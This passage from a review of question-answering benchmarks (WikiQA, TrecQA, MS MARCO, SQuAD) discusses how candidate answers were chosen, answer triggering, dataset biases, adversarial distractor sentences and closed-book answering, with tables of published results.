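| Paragraph vectors | 0.521 | 0.511 |
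| Neural network | 0.559 | 0.619 |
| Paragraph vectors with word counts | 0.676 | 0.598 |
| Neural network with word counts | 0.695 | 0.652 |

Weighted word counting beats the plain network by 5 points on TrecQA but loses to it by 11 on WikiQA. Seven of the 21 pairs of methods change order between the two sets, and four of those involve the plain network.

A researcher could have used either set to find the best system, because the network with word counts comes first on WikiQA and practically ties for first on TrecQA. But the two sets would have led to opposite conclusions about whether to count words or model whole sentences. Adding word counts to the network gains 14 points on TrecQA and only 3 on WikiQA.

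This version of TrecQA has only 68 test questions, so the network would have closed the gap by getting three or four more entirely right. The WikiQA result is more reliable because the gap is wider and there are 243 test questions.

### How much the filter explains

A rough calculation gives an idea of the most that the filter could do. Suppose that weighted word counting ranks every WikiQA answer without shared words last in a list of ten, which scores 0.1, and that each is the only answer to its question. If a filter removed this fifth of the questions, the method's MAP would rise from 0.510 to

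(0.510 − 0.203 × 0.1) / 0.797 ≈ 0.61.

That almost equals the network's 0.619 on the full set. The network would probably gain too, since these questions are likely to be hard for it as well. The filter could account for much of the network's lead on WikiQA. But on these assumptions it would not put word counting 5 points ahead, as it is on TrecQA, so something else must contribute.

One possible explanation is the search that came before the filter. Teams found TREC's documents largely by searching for the question's words, which favours documents containing several of them, while the filter requires only one.

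TrecQA's candidates come from many news stories, so the name of the subject helps to separate relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. The name helps less in WikiQA, where the candidates come from the summary of one article. Nearly every sentence there is about the subject, and many refer to it only as "it" or "the series". WikiQA's workers judged each sentence as if such references were clear. For "How long was I Love Lucy on the air?", the correct sentence gives the dates when "the black-and-white series" ran. A method that counts words shared with the question would miss this sentence, mainly because the programme's name is in the page title and not in the sentence.

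The datasets also differ in their questions. Yang, Yih and Meek classified these automatically and found that 36% of WikiQA's questions ask for a description or definition, compared with 7% of TrecQA's. Questions that ask for a person or a number make up 38% of WikiQA and 60% of TrecQA.

Finally, the network had 2,118 training questions on WikiQA and only 94 on TrecQA, whereas word counting needs no training. The paragraph vectors help to separate this effect from the others, because they do not learn from labelled answers either. They score 9 points below weighted word counting on TrecQA and match it on WikiQA. The network improves by 16 points relative to word counting between the same two sets. A method that gains nothing from the extra labels therefore shows a shift more than half as large as the network's.

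A closer test of word overlap would keep the candidates fixed and change only the wording of the question. *SelQA* (Jurczyk, Zhai and Choi, 2016), which introduced a dataset of 7,904 questions on Wikipedia, comes close to this. Paid workers wrote questions about a section of an article, and workers then rephrased them in different terms. The share of a question's words that appear in its answer fell from about 45% to 38%. Four neural systems ranked the sentences of the section, and their MRR was between 4.5 and 5.3 points lower on the rephrased questions. Lower overlap made the task harder but did not change the order of the four systems.

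In a second test, the candidates were all the sentences in the top five sections that a search engine returned from all of Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the system ranked a correct sentence first, apparently counting only questions with an answer in the list.

| System | Original questions | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with word counts | 46.2 | 31.5 |
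| The same with grammatical matching around shared words | 55.1 | 38.5 |
| Recurrent network without word counts | 44.4 | 42.2 |

Here the order does change. The system that uses no word counts goes from last to first, because it loses only 2 points while the others lose 15 and 17. This supports the view that word overlap can decide which method wins, but rephrasing the questions also changed which sections the search engine returned, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. The sections returned for any question tend to contain many of its words, which may make counting shared words a poor way to find the right sentence.

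### Answer triggering

WikiQA also made it possible to test answer triggering, which TrecQA's construction rules out. In this task, a system must decide whether any candidate answers the question and, if so, choose one that does. Yang, Yih and Meek introduced it because any search can return results that contain no answer.

Their system scores every candidate and answers with the top one if its score is above a threshold. An answer is right if the sentence is labeled "correct". Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, recall is the share of answerable questions that it gets right, and F1 again combines the two. The network with word counts had a precision of 26.1%, recall of 37.0% and F1 of 30.6%. WikiQA's test set has 633 questions, of which 243 are answerable, so these percentages mean that the system answered 345 questions and got 90 right and 255 wrong.

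On the 243 answerable questions, the same system has an MRR of 0.665, which suggests that it usually puts a correct sentence near the top. Papers usually report WikiQA results on these questions only, which leaves out the other 390 test questions. A system that always ranked a correct sentence first when there was one, and answered all 633 questions, would have an MRR of 1 on the answerable questions but a precision of 38.4% (243/633) and an F1 of 55.5% on the full test set.

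Ranking scores also don't reflect some improvements in answer triggering. When Yang, Yih and Meek added question length as an input to their system, F1 rose to 32.2%. MAP and MRR could not reflect this gain, because question length is the same for every candidate on a list.

### Later results on triggering

Li and Wu (2017), in *Hierarchical Gated Recurrent Neural Tensor Network for Answer Triggering*, tested two models that had done very well at ranking, and each reached an F1 of only about 32%. They then had their own model process the neighbouring sentences before scoring a candidate, and gave it a richer way to compare the candidate with the question. These changes raised its F1 from 30.5% to 42.6%.

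Two of their examples show why context helps. For "what is korean money called", a version of the model without context gave the correct sentence about the won a score of 0.243. For "where to write to mother angelica", it gave 0.305 to the opening sentence of the American nun's Wikipedia summary, which contains no address. No threshold can accept the first sentence and reject the second. With context, the scores were 0.492 and 0.024. Both versions ranked the sentences about Korean money in the same order, so MRR for that question would not have improved.

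Earlier systems learned to score one sentence at a time and added the threshold afterwards. In *An End-to-End Deep Framework for Answer Triggering*, Zhao, Su and colleagues (2017) instead trained their system by penalising three errors directly: answering when no candidate is correct, declining to answer when one is, and ranking an incorrect sentence above a correct one. Gupta and colleagues combined a neural network with measures of how well the grammatical structures of question and sentence match, and also tested BM25 with a threshold. All the results below are percentages for WikiQA's test questions.

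| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with a threshold (Gupta and colleagues) | 21.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 |
| Network with word counts (Yang, Yih and Meek) | 26.1 | 37.0 | 30.6 |
| Convolutional network with grammatical matching (Jurczyk, Zhai and Choi) | 29.4 | 48.6 | 36.7 |
| Network with grammatical matching (Gupta and colleagues) | 35.7 | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| Network that reads neighbouring sentences (Li and Wu) | 40.9 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
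| Training on the whole candidate list (Zhao and colleagues) | 33.5 | 60.9 | 43.3 |

The system with the best F1 in the table is wrong two out of three times it answers. Li and Wu's system has almost the same F1, but it answers less often and is right more often when it does. Which system is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and F1 doesn't take that into account.

All of these systems still had the page users clicked. When Jurczyk, Deshmane and Choi replaced it with the top five paragraphs from their own search, 87.5% of WikiQA's questions had no labelled answer among the candidates. A model trained on SelQA had the best F1, 24.3%, and one trained on WikiQA scored 13.3%.

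*Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation* (2024) applies the same idea to search results. It describes a classifier that estimates whether each sentence in the top passages contributes to an answer. The method combines these estimates within each passage, then across passages, to decide whether the question is answerable. This suits questions whose answer is spread over several sentences. WikiQA's labels do not cover such answers, because a sentence is labelled correct only if it answers the question on its own.

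### Answer selection in industry

Companies have continued to work on answer selection because a whole sentence makes a natural spoken reply. *In Situ Answer Sentence Selection at Web-scale* (Zhang, Vu and Moschitti, 2022) describes a system developed at Amazon Alexa AI that uses a collection of about 100 million web documents. The standard method scores every candidate sentence separately, whereas this system first ranks passages, then processes the best one as a whole to pick a sentence from it. The share of questions with a correct top answer rose from 48.9% to 55.4%, and the time per question fell from about 2.5 seconds to half a second.

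One example question is "What is the biggest fish in the world?" The standard method chose a sentence that calls the taimen, a kind of trout, the biggest fish "in the water". The sentence came from a passage about fishing in Loreto, Mexico. The new system chose a sentence naming the whale shark.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the sentence picker alone, on passages that contain a correct answer, and report a performance of 99.98%. With so few sentences to choose from, nearly all the difficulty lies in finding the right passage. The system would have looked almost perfect on a benchmark that supplied the passage, but it answers little more than half of the questions correctly when it also has to rank the passages.

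Even that lower figure is based on sentences preselected by a model. To create the labels, Zhang and colleagues retrieved up to 1,000 documents per question, split them into sentences and used an existing answer selection model to choose 15 for people to judge. They then built the test passages around the judged sentences. The model replaces TrecQA's word filter, but judges still never saw correct sentences that it ranked below the top 15.

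## How the passages of MS MARCO were chosen

Bing, a commercial search engine, preselected the passages in MS MARCO. Microsoft took the questions from Bing's query logs and the passages from its search results. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) describe the process in *MS MARCO*, which they updated in 2018, after the dataset had grown from 100,000 questions to about a million.

### From a query to a marked passage

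A classifier first picked out queries that a short passage could probably answer. *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports that these make up between 10% and 20% of Bing's English queries. The classifier was meant to exclude queries that name a website ("youtube"), need a long answer ("beef wellington recipe") or concern a purchase ("buy xbox live"). Some of the remaining queries are fragments, such as "barack obama age". About 53% ask for a description, 26% for a number and 6% for a person.

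Bing then searched the web for each question, and its passage retrieval system extracted about ten passages from the documents it found. Paid editors read these in Bing's order. They wrote an answer in their own words, using only information from the passages, and marked the ones they had used. For "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada", a question about student aid, one passage lists the eligible groups as citizens, permanent residents and protected persons. For some questions, a second editor rewrote the answer so it would make sense when read aloud. The answer "16" to "tablespoon in cup" became "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup."

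If the passages did not contain an answer, the editors said so, which happened for about 35% of the questions.

This method has one clear advantage over TrecQA's word filter. Bing's ranking uses information that researchers don't have, including billions of past queries, so Craswell and colleagues argue that the marked passages don't favour a standard academic method such as BM25. But Bing has already done the retrieval before the benchmark begins.

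### Three tasks under one name

Researchers use this material for three main tasks, which test different amounts of retrieval.

| Task | What the system receives | What it produces | Retrieval tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | A question and about ten passages from Bing | A written answer, or a statement that there is none | None, apart from telling useful passages from useless ones among the ten |
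| Re-ranking | A question and 1,000 passages from BM25 | A ranking of those passages | The second stage of a search, after BM25 has done the first |
| Full ranking | A question and a corpus of 8.8 million passages | A ranked list from the corpus | The whole search, but in a corpus made of Bing's results |

The answering task resembles WikiQA's answer triggering, because a system has to recognise when its passages don't answer the question. Bajaj and colleagues trained a reader to mark a span in each passage and return the one it was most confident about. They scored it with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the system's answer. The reader scored 0.268 on the original dataset but only 0.150 on the 2018 version, mainly because it couldn't tell when a question had no answer. Human editors scored 0.737, which somewhat overstates human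 performance because five editors answered each question and only the answer closest to the reference counted.

The makers of MS MARCO call it reading comprehension, while Yang and colleagues call it answer selection. Each label fits one of these tasks. Answering from Bing's passages is reading comprehension, with ten passages where SQuAD has one. Re-ranking is answer selection with an unusually long list of candidates. Neither label fits full ranking, a retrieval task that was just starting at TREC when Yang and colleagues wrote in 2019.

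None of the three tasks is end-to-end question answering, because the one that requires an answer supplies the passages. Systems have to search only in a task that does not require an answer.

### The ceiling on re-ranking

The TREC Deep Learning track, which ran from 2019 to 2023, offered both re-ranking and full ranking, along with a parallel task on whole documents. Participants submitted their rankings before any official labels existed. NIST's assessors then graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (devoted to the question and containing the exact answer).

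The track's main score is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) at 10. It is the sum of the grades of the first ten passages, with less weight given to those further down, divided by the highest possible sum. A second score, normalised cumulative gain (NCG), measures how much of the relevant material a list contains, regardless of order. If a corpus holds three relevant passages with grades 3, 2 and 1, and a list contains the ones graded 3 and 1, the list's NCG is 4/6, or 0.67.

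A re-ranker cannot raise NCG, because reordering a list doesn't change its contents. In the 2019 results, nearly every re-ranking run has an NCG of 0.686, the value for the 1,000 passages that the organisers supplied. The best full ranking run reached 0.829. Choosing the supplied passages with better word matching would have been enough to raise the re-ranking runs' NCG. A BM25 run with default settings scored 0.749, and one that also added related words to the query scored 0.819.

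The low ceiling had little effect on the main score, however. The best full ranking run had an NDCG of 0.765 and the best re-ranking run 0.738, a difference of less than 4%. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* reports that assessors found more than ten relevant passages for 35 of the 43 test questions, which may explain the small difference, since a list could miss a third of the relevant passages and still fill the first ten places well.

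The limit on re-rankers' scores is stricter on the public MS MARCO leaderboard, which uses the editors' marks and MRR. Most questions there have only one marked passage. If BM25 leaves that passage out of the 1,000, every re-ranker scores zero on the question, however good the other passages are.

### A corpus made of search results

Full ranking tests retrieval, since a system must search all 8.8 million passages itself. But MS MARCO built this corpus by pooling the passages that Bing had returned for its million questions, including the test questions. The corpus contains no other passages, and each question contributed almost nine distinct ones on average. A system is therefore tested on a corpus that already includes Bing's best results for each test question.

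MS MARCO contains on average 2.8 passages from each web page, the ones that Bing selected as useful for some question, whereas an ordinary corpus would also contain the rest of the page. Knowing which page a passage came from could therefore help a system guess the answer to a test question, and the track's organisers forbade participants to use that information.

The choice of test questions made the search even easier. In 2019, NIST considered only questions for which the median document run had an MRR above 0 and no higher than 0.5, based on the editors' marks. The upper limit removed easy questions, but the lower limit removed those for which most systems had failed to find the marked document at all, where retrieval matters most.

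### Added titles

Some researchers broke the rule about source pages without knowing it. Lassance and Clinchant (2023), in *The tale of two MS MARCO*, found that two versions of the corpus were in use, the official one and one in which 64.5% of the passages included the title of their web page. The second version had spread through Tevatron, a popular toolkit for training learned retrievers. Many papers did not mention which version they had used.

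A title can make a passage much easier to find. For the question "what year was the maastricht treaty", the official corpus has 101 passages that contain both "Maastricht" and "treaty". Only eight passages have the treaty's name in their title, and the marked passage is one of them. Marked passages are also more likely than others to have a title. Most papers use the development questions for testing, and 73.4% of those questions have a marked passage with a title.

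Lassance and Clinchant trained and tested the same models on both versions. In the table, SPLADE is a retriever that learns weights for words, and the re-ranker reorders the top 50 passages from a search that did not use titles.

| System | Corpus | Development questions (MRR) | TREC 2019 (NDCG) | TREC 2020 (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned retriever | Official | 0.338 | 0.658 | 0.671 |
| Learned retriever | With titles | 0.353 | 0.660 | 0.631 |
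| SPLADE | Official | 0.377 | 0.723 | 0.705 |
| SPLADE | With titles | 0.385 | 0.706 | 0.671 |
| Re-ranker (RankT5) | Official | 0.429 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Re-ranker (RankT5) | With titles | 0.443 | 0.763 | 0.757 |

All three systems improve on the development questions, but none improves by more than a fraction of a point on the TREC questions, whose assessors did not see titles. The learned retriever's gain of 1.5 points is about as large as the gain from one published training method to the next (0.326 to 0.340), so a reported advance could come entirely from the titles.

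The text of the titles seems to matter more than their presence. When Lassance and Clinchant marked which passages had a title but left out the titles themselves, SPLADE scored 0.376 on the development questions, no better than on the official corpus. Using titles is sensible in a real search engine, but it is a problem when a system that has them is compared with one that does not.

### The second version and the held-out questions

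A second version of the ranking data, usually called v2, came out in 2021. It draws on the 2.7 million web pages behind the first version that were still available, plus 9.2 million others of a kind that had given useful passages for past Bing queries. An algorithm that did not use the questions selected the most promising passages from each page, about 12 per page. The resulting corpus has 138 million passages, nearly 16 times as many as the first. Participants may use the link between a passage and its page.

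The way the old corpus was made still affected the new one, because only old pages can carry an editor's mark and a model trained on the marks can learn to prefer old pages. In a random ranking, old pages would take 22.5% of the top ten places. Most systems should exceed that, because the old pages were chosen for these questions and more of them are relevant. But in some document runs the share was about 72%, and those runs were among the best by the editors' marks but not the best by NIST's grades. About 72% of pairs of runs were in the same order under both sets of labels, and this rose to 78% when Craswell and colleagues removed the new pages from the rankings and the labels.

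In 2021 the corpus still included Bing's results for the test questions, where the pages were available. The organisers made a larger change in 2022, when they used questions that had gone through the same process after the original million, so neither corpus had been built using Bing's results for them. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track*, call this more realistic, since no ordinary corpus comes with Bing's results added. The table compares the best passage runs from each year by NDCG at 10.

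| Year | Passages in corpus | Bing's results for test questions added | Supplied list | Best re-ranking run | Best full ranking run | Lead of full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.8 million | Yes | 1,000 | 0.738 | 0.765 | 4% |
| 2020 | 8.8 million | Yes | 1,000 | – | – | None |
| 2021 | 138 million | Where available | 100 | 0.708 | 0.749 | 6% |
| 2022 | 138 million | No | 100 | 0.529 | 0.718 | 36% |
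| 2023 | 138 million | No | 100 | 0.393 | 0.699 | 78% |

The size of the corpus and the length of the supplied list both changed in 2021, but full ranking's lead over re-ranking hardly changed. The lead jumped in 2022, when the questions changed. The supplied list also got much worse that year, and its NCG fell from 0.386 to 0.183. This suggests that Bing's passages had been raising the re-rankers' score.

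Craswell and colleagues are cautious about comparing percentages between years. They say the gap may also reflect better search methods or less effort by teams on re-ranking, which accounted for only 11 of the 100 passage runs in 2022. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the team with the best re-ranking run scored 0.714 when it did its own search. A change in how assessors handled duplicate passages may also have affected NCG.

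The new questions also changed how the methods compared. Runs that used a pretrained language model had led every year, but their advantage over the best traditional run grew from between 36% and 42% to 125%. The best run that used a learned retriever alone, without re-ranking, fell from 10% behind the winner in 2021 to 23% behind in 2022.

The track ended in 2023 with another round on v2. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best runs prompted large language models, probably to reorder a few passages found by methods that need less computation. The best re-ranking run also prompted a large language model, so the wide gap that year was not due to only one side using one. However, only four runs tried re-ranking.

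Of the 82 test questions in 2023, 51 came from Bing's users, and language models wrote the other 31 from passages drawn at random from the corpus. About 92% of pairs of systems ranked in the same order on the real questions as on the machine-written ones. But the machine-written questions partly restore the old guarantee of an answer, because at least one passage in the corpus should answer each of them.

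By then the track had moved to v2, while the public leaderboards still used the first version, whose corpus includes Bing's results for the test questions.

### The questions that editors could not answer

Both ranking tasks leave out questions for which the editors found no answer in Bing's passages, since these have no marked passage to score against. Gupta and MacAvaney (2022) report in *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO* that this excludes 38% of the training questions and 45% of the development questions. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that passed a selection, which here are the questions whose answers Bing had already found.

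Most of the discarded questions are reasonable. Gupta and MacAvaney read 150 of them and found only four badly formed. For another 20, the editor had overlooked an answer. For the remaining 126, Bing's passages contained no answer or only part of one.

They then took 50 of the sound questions and searched for answers in the first version of the corpus. BM25 ranked an answer in its top ten for 28 of them. monoT5, a neural re-ranker applied to BM25's top 100, did so for 34. Only 15 questions went unanswered by all four methods they tried. The missing answers were often in passages that Bing had returned for another question.

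Another of their figures indicates that the cutoff at ten passages was arbitrary. If the editors had seen only Bing's first passage, 8,192 development questions would have been kept. The second passage adds 7,340 questions, and the gains then shrink slowly. Going from nine passages to the full list still adds 4,233, so a longer list would probably have kept thousands more.

The loss of unanswered questions also changed the mix of question types. Editors could not answer 47% of the questions that asked for a description or a number, but only 28% of those that asked for a location, so location questions are overrepresented in the ranking tasks.

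The effect on scores is less clear. Gupta and MacAvaney could not label all the discarded questions, so they simulated stricter versions of the dataset by pretending that editors had read fewer passages.

| Passages read by editors | BM25 (MRR) | monoT5 (MRR) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.174 | 0.332 |
| 5 | 0.182 | 0.350 |
| 10 or more | 0.187 | 0.365 |

Scores rise as more questions are kept, whereas they would be expected to fall if the questions that Bing handled badly were harder in general. The order of the four methods stays the same throughout. This is only weak evidence that the bias leaves rankings intact, because the methods' scores are far apart to begin with and the simulation covers only questions for which Bing returned an answer somewhere in its list.

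The bias can also affect training. A monoT5 model trained only on questions answered by Bing's first passage did worse than one trained on the full set, by up to 9.9% on MS MARCO questions and up to 3.5% on a collection of news articles.

The later versions kept this selection. Moving the editors' marks to v2 raised the share of training questions without a marked passage from 38% to 65%, because many pages had changed or disappeared. For the held-out questions of 2022 and 2023, the organisers kept Bing's results out of the corpus but still used only questions that an editor could answer from those results.

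## How SQuAD's questions were written, and what happens when the passage is altered or removed

Rajpurkar and colleagues built SQuAD by choosing paragraphs and paying people to write questions about them, so nobody had to search for text that might answer a question. WikiQA and MS MARCO did require that search, because they started from questions.

SQuAD was meant to test reading, with a dataset large enough to train neural networks and written by people rather than programs. Earlier reading datasets had one quality or the other. Paid workers wrote the stories and questions in MCTest, but it had only 2,640 questions. Programs made the largest datasets by deleting a word from a news summary or a children's book and asking for the missing word.

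### From paragraph to question

Rajpurkar and colleagues drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a score based on how many pages link to an article and how prominent those pages are. They dropped paragraphs of fewer than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs. Workers in the United States and Canada, paid $9 an hour, spent about four minutes on each paragraph. They wrote up to five questions about it, 4.6 on average, and highlighted the shortest piece of text that answered each one.

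Workers writing SQuAD's questions saw a reminder above every paragraph to use their own words, and the website disabled copy and paste. When Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 questions, each one differed in wording or grammar from the sentence that answered it. The grammar differed in 64% of cases, and a synonym replaced a key word in 33%. Only 14% required the reader to combine sentences or work out what a word like "they" referred to.

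### Shared words

Even so, the questions kept many of the paragraph's words. In *A Study on Efficiency, Accuracy and Document Structure for Answer Sentence Selection*, Bonadiman and Moschitti (2020) turned SQuAD into an answer selection task by splitting each paragraph into sentences, then tried very simple rules for picking the sentence with the answer. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each rule picked a correct sentence.

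| Rule | SQuAD | WikiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18.3 | 14.4 |
| First sentence | 30.5 | 46.1 |
| Most words shared with the question | 65.5 | 32.5 |
| Most shared words, with ties going to the earlier sentence | 73.1 | 56.4 |

Counting shared words works twice as well on SQuAD as on WikiQA. Bonadiman and Moschitti attribute this to SQuAD's workers writing their questions just after reading the answer. The first-sentence rule works better on WikiQA. People who type a question into a search engine often want the general facts that open an encyclopedia article, whereas SQuAD's workers had to find something to ask about every part of a paragraph.

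A different measure seems to contradict this. Jurczyk, Deshmane and Choi found that 32% of the words in a SQuAD question also appear in the answer sentence, compared with 47% for WikiQA. But SQuAD's questions are longer, so they share more words with the answer sentence, about 3.7 against 3.0. Overlap also helps a system pick the right sentence only if the wrong sentences have less of it. The subject's name does little to distinguish the sentences of a WikiQA summary, whereas a SQuAD question usually asks about a detail that only one sentence mentions. The same overlap helps a keyword search such as BM25 when a system has to find SQuAD's paragraphs itself.

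### Questions that need their paragraph

One SQuAD question is "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" The accompanying paragraph lists a university's current faculty, including "Shakespeare scholar David Bevington", so a reader can answer immediately. Without the paragraph, the question has no definite answer because it names neither the university nor the date.

Other examples are "What type of architecture is represented in the majestic churches?" and "How many times did the Denver defense force Newton into turnovers?" Only the paragraphs identify the city and the football game. This is a fault when researchers use the same questions to test a system that must search all of Wikipedia, though not in a reading test, where the paragraph is always present. Even a perfect search engine could not determine which faculty the writer meant.

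### Withholding the question or the passage

A reading test should be impossible for a system that has only the question or only the passage. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) checked whether this was true of several datasets. For the passage-only test, they paired each passage and its answer with a random question. For the question-only test on SQuAD, they replaced each passage with random words and scattered the answers to that passage's questions among them. They retrained a model on each altered version. For SQuAD they used QANet, then one of the strongest models on the leaderboard.

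| Dataset | Both | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN news articles (accuracy) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What news articles (accuracy) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's books, missing verbs (accuracy) | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |

On the Children's Book Test, the model did better without the story than with it. SQuAD came out best by a wide margin, and Kaushik and Lipton say it was designed with unusual care.

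The passage-only score is still well above the 4.3 that Rajpurkar and colleagues report for random guessing. A paragraph has about five questions, so a model that identified every span the workers had asked about, but did not know which question applied, would be right about one time in five. QANet's exact match was 10.9%, about half that rate. QANet had apparently learned what kinds of phrases people tend to ask about.

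The experiment shows that a reader needs both the question and the passage, but so does a program that counts the words they share. Researchers had to change the passage in other ways to find out how much understanding a high score requires.

### How much of the passage matters

For *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018), Min, Zhong and colleagues read 50 SQuAD questions with their paragraphs, which average five sentences. Forty-five questions could be answered from one sentence, three needed two sentences, and one needed three or more. The remaining question asked which "famous English Victorian author" had papers in a library. They counted it as unanswerable because the paragraph mentions Charles Dickens but doesn't say he was English or Victorian.

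They then trained and tested two readers on only the sentence that contains the answer. One reader's F1 rose from 83.1 to 85.1 and the other's from 79.9 to 84.3. Removing the rest of the passage helped slightly, which suggests that it was mainly a distraction.

Finding the right sentence was not hard either. A weighted count of words and phrases shared with the question picked it 81.2% of the time, and a trained selector picked it 91.2% of the time. For most SQuAD questions, then, a system has to choose one sentence out of about five and mark a phrase in it. Choosing the sentence is answer selection with very few candidates. On NewsQA, where passages average 20 sentences, the same weighted count picked the right sentence only 49.8% of the time.

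The sample of 50 is small, but the results for the two readers come from the whole development set and agree with it.

### Adding a distracting sentence

If a reader mostly looks for a sentence that resembles the question, a false sentence with the right words should fool it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this by adding one sentence to the end of a paragraph and leaving the question and its answer unchanged. They made the sentence in four steps:

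1. They altered the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with opposites and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
2. They chose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. A set of about 50 rules combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
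4. Paid workers corrected the grammar, and others removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

In another example, the question is which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the paragraph is John Elway. After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", a strong model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

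They tested 16 published readers on 1,000 questions. In the harsher version, they tried up to five added sentences for each question and kept the one that lowered that reader's score the most. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the milder version, they picked one of the sentences at random, and average F1 fell to 46.6. The table shows scores for some of the readers and for humans.

| Reader | Original | Random added sentence | Worst added sentence |
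|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| BiDAF (ensemble) | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 |
| Mnemonic Reader (ensemble) | 79.1 | 55.3 | 46.2 |
| Mnemonic Reader (single) | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| Match-LSTM (single) | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 45.1 | 37.8 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The human scores matter because a trick sentence that also misleads people proves little about a model. People lost only 3.4 points in the milder test. They lost more in the harsher one, partly because it counts the worst of up to five attempts and so picks up their occasional slips. Jia and Liang also read 100 of BiDAF's failures and found only one in which the added sentence could count as an answer.

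The ranking of the readers changed too. Of the 120 pairs among the 16 readers, 33 swap order between the original test and the milder altered one. Many of those swaps involve gaps of a point or two, which could be due to chance with 1,000 questions. But the two versions of Mnemonic Reader, originally fourth and seventh, moved to the top with a lead of five points. Jia and Liang suggest that a component for linking distant parts of a paragraph helped both versions gather all the evidence for the true answer.

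The added sentences were written to deceive the reading models, which a search engine does not do, so the test exaggerates the effect of ordinary retrieval. SQuAD's training paragraphs also contain nothing like these sentences, so the models had not learned to handle them. According to a follow-up by the same group, models trained on similar examples are much harder to fool this way.

### Questions without an answer in the passage

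*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), which introduced the follow-up dataset SQuAD 2.0, traces many of the weaknesses of reading comprehension models to the guarantee that every passage contains the answer. A model then only has to find the span that fits best, without checking that the text supports it. The original dataset is now called SQuAD 1.1.

Paid workers wrote 53,775 questions that SQuAD's paragraphs do not answer. Each question had to mention things in its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the treaty, and a system that looks for the nearest name will choose the Act. In a sample of 100 such questions, 7 were in fact answerable.

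About half of the test questions are unanswerable, and a program gets full marks on those only by declining to answer, so a program that always declines scores 48.9.

| Reader | F1 on SQuAD 1.1 | F1 on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| DocumentQA | 81.0 | 62.3 |
| DocumentQA with ELMo, a pretrained language model | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| People | 91.2 | 89.5 |

The best model scored 5 points below people on the first version of SQuAD and 23 points below them on the second. DocumentQA's lead over BiDAF-No-Answer shrank from almost 4 points to 0.2.

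These questions only loosely resemble the ones an end-to-end system faces when retrieval fails. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang also tried a method closer to retrieval, pairing ordinary SQuAD questions with other paragraphs from the same article that shared words with the question. The best reader scored 83.0 on the resulting dataset, against 67.6 on the development questions of SQuAD 2.0. Questions paired with a paragraph on the same subject were much easier to reject than questions people had deliberately written to look answerable.

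### How later models compare

All of these scores are for reading comprehension models from 2016 to 2018. By 2018, some systems had passed the human exact match score on SQuAD 1.1, and in 2019 systems built on larger pretrained language models passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0.

Distraction remains a problem, though a smaller one. Amiraz and colleagues found that hard distractors lowered the scores of language models from 2024 by 6 to 12 points, whereas Jia and Liang's random sentence lowered the older models' scores by 29 points on average. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different questions and different kinds of distractor.

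SQuAD has also become less useful for testing new models because they may be able to answer its questions from their training data, without the passage. Current models learn from huge collections of web text, and SQuAD's questions and answers have been on the web since 2016, as have the Wikipedia articles behind them.

### Answering with no passage

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, tested how well a language model can answer questions from such knowledge alone. The model, T5, had learned from web text by filling in missing words, and they trained it further on pairs of questions and answers. They then gave it questions with no accompanying text and no means of searching, a task they called closed-book question answering.

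Some models also received extra training on Wikipedia sentences with a name or a date removed. The table gives exact-match scores on three sets of questions. The last two systems listed search Wikipedia.

| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million parameters | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| T5, 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 |
| T5, 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
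| T5, 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
| T5, 11 billion, with extra training on names and dates | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| ORQA (Lee and colleagues) | 33.3 | 36.4 | 47.1 |
| Learned retriever and reader (Karpukhin and colleagues) | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 |

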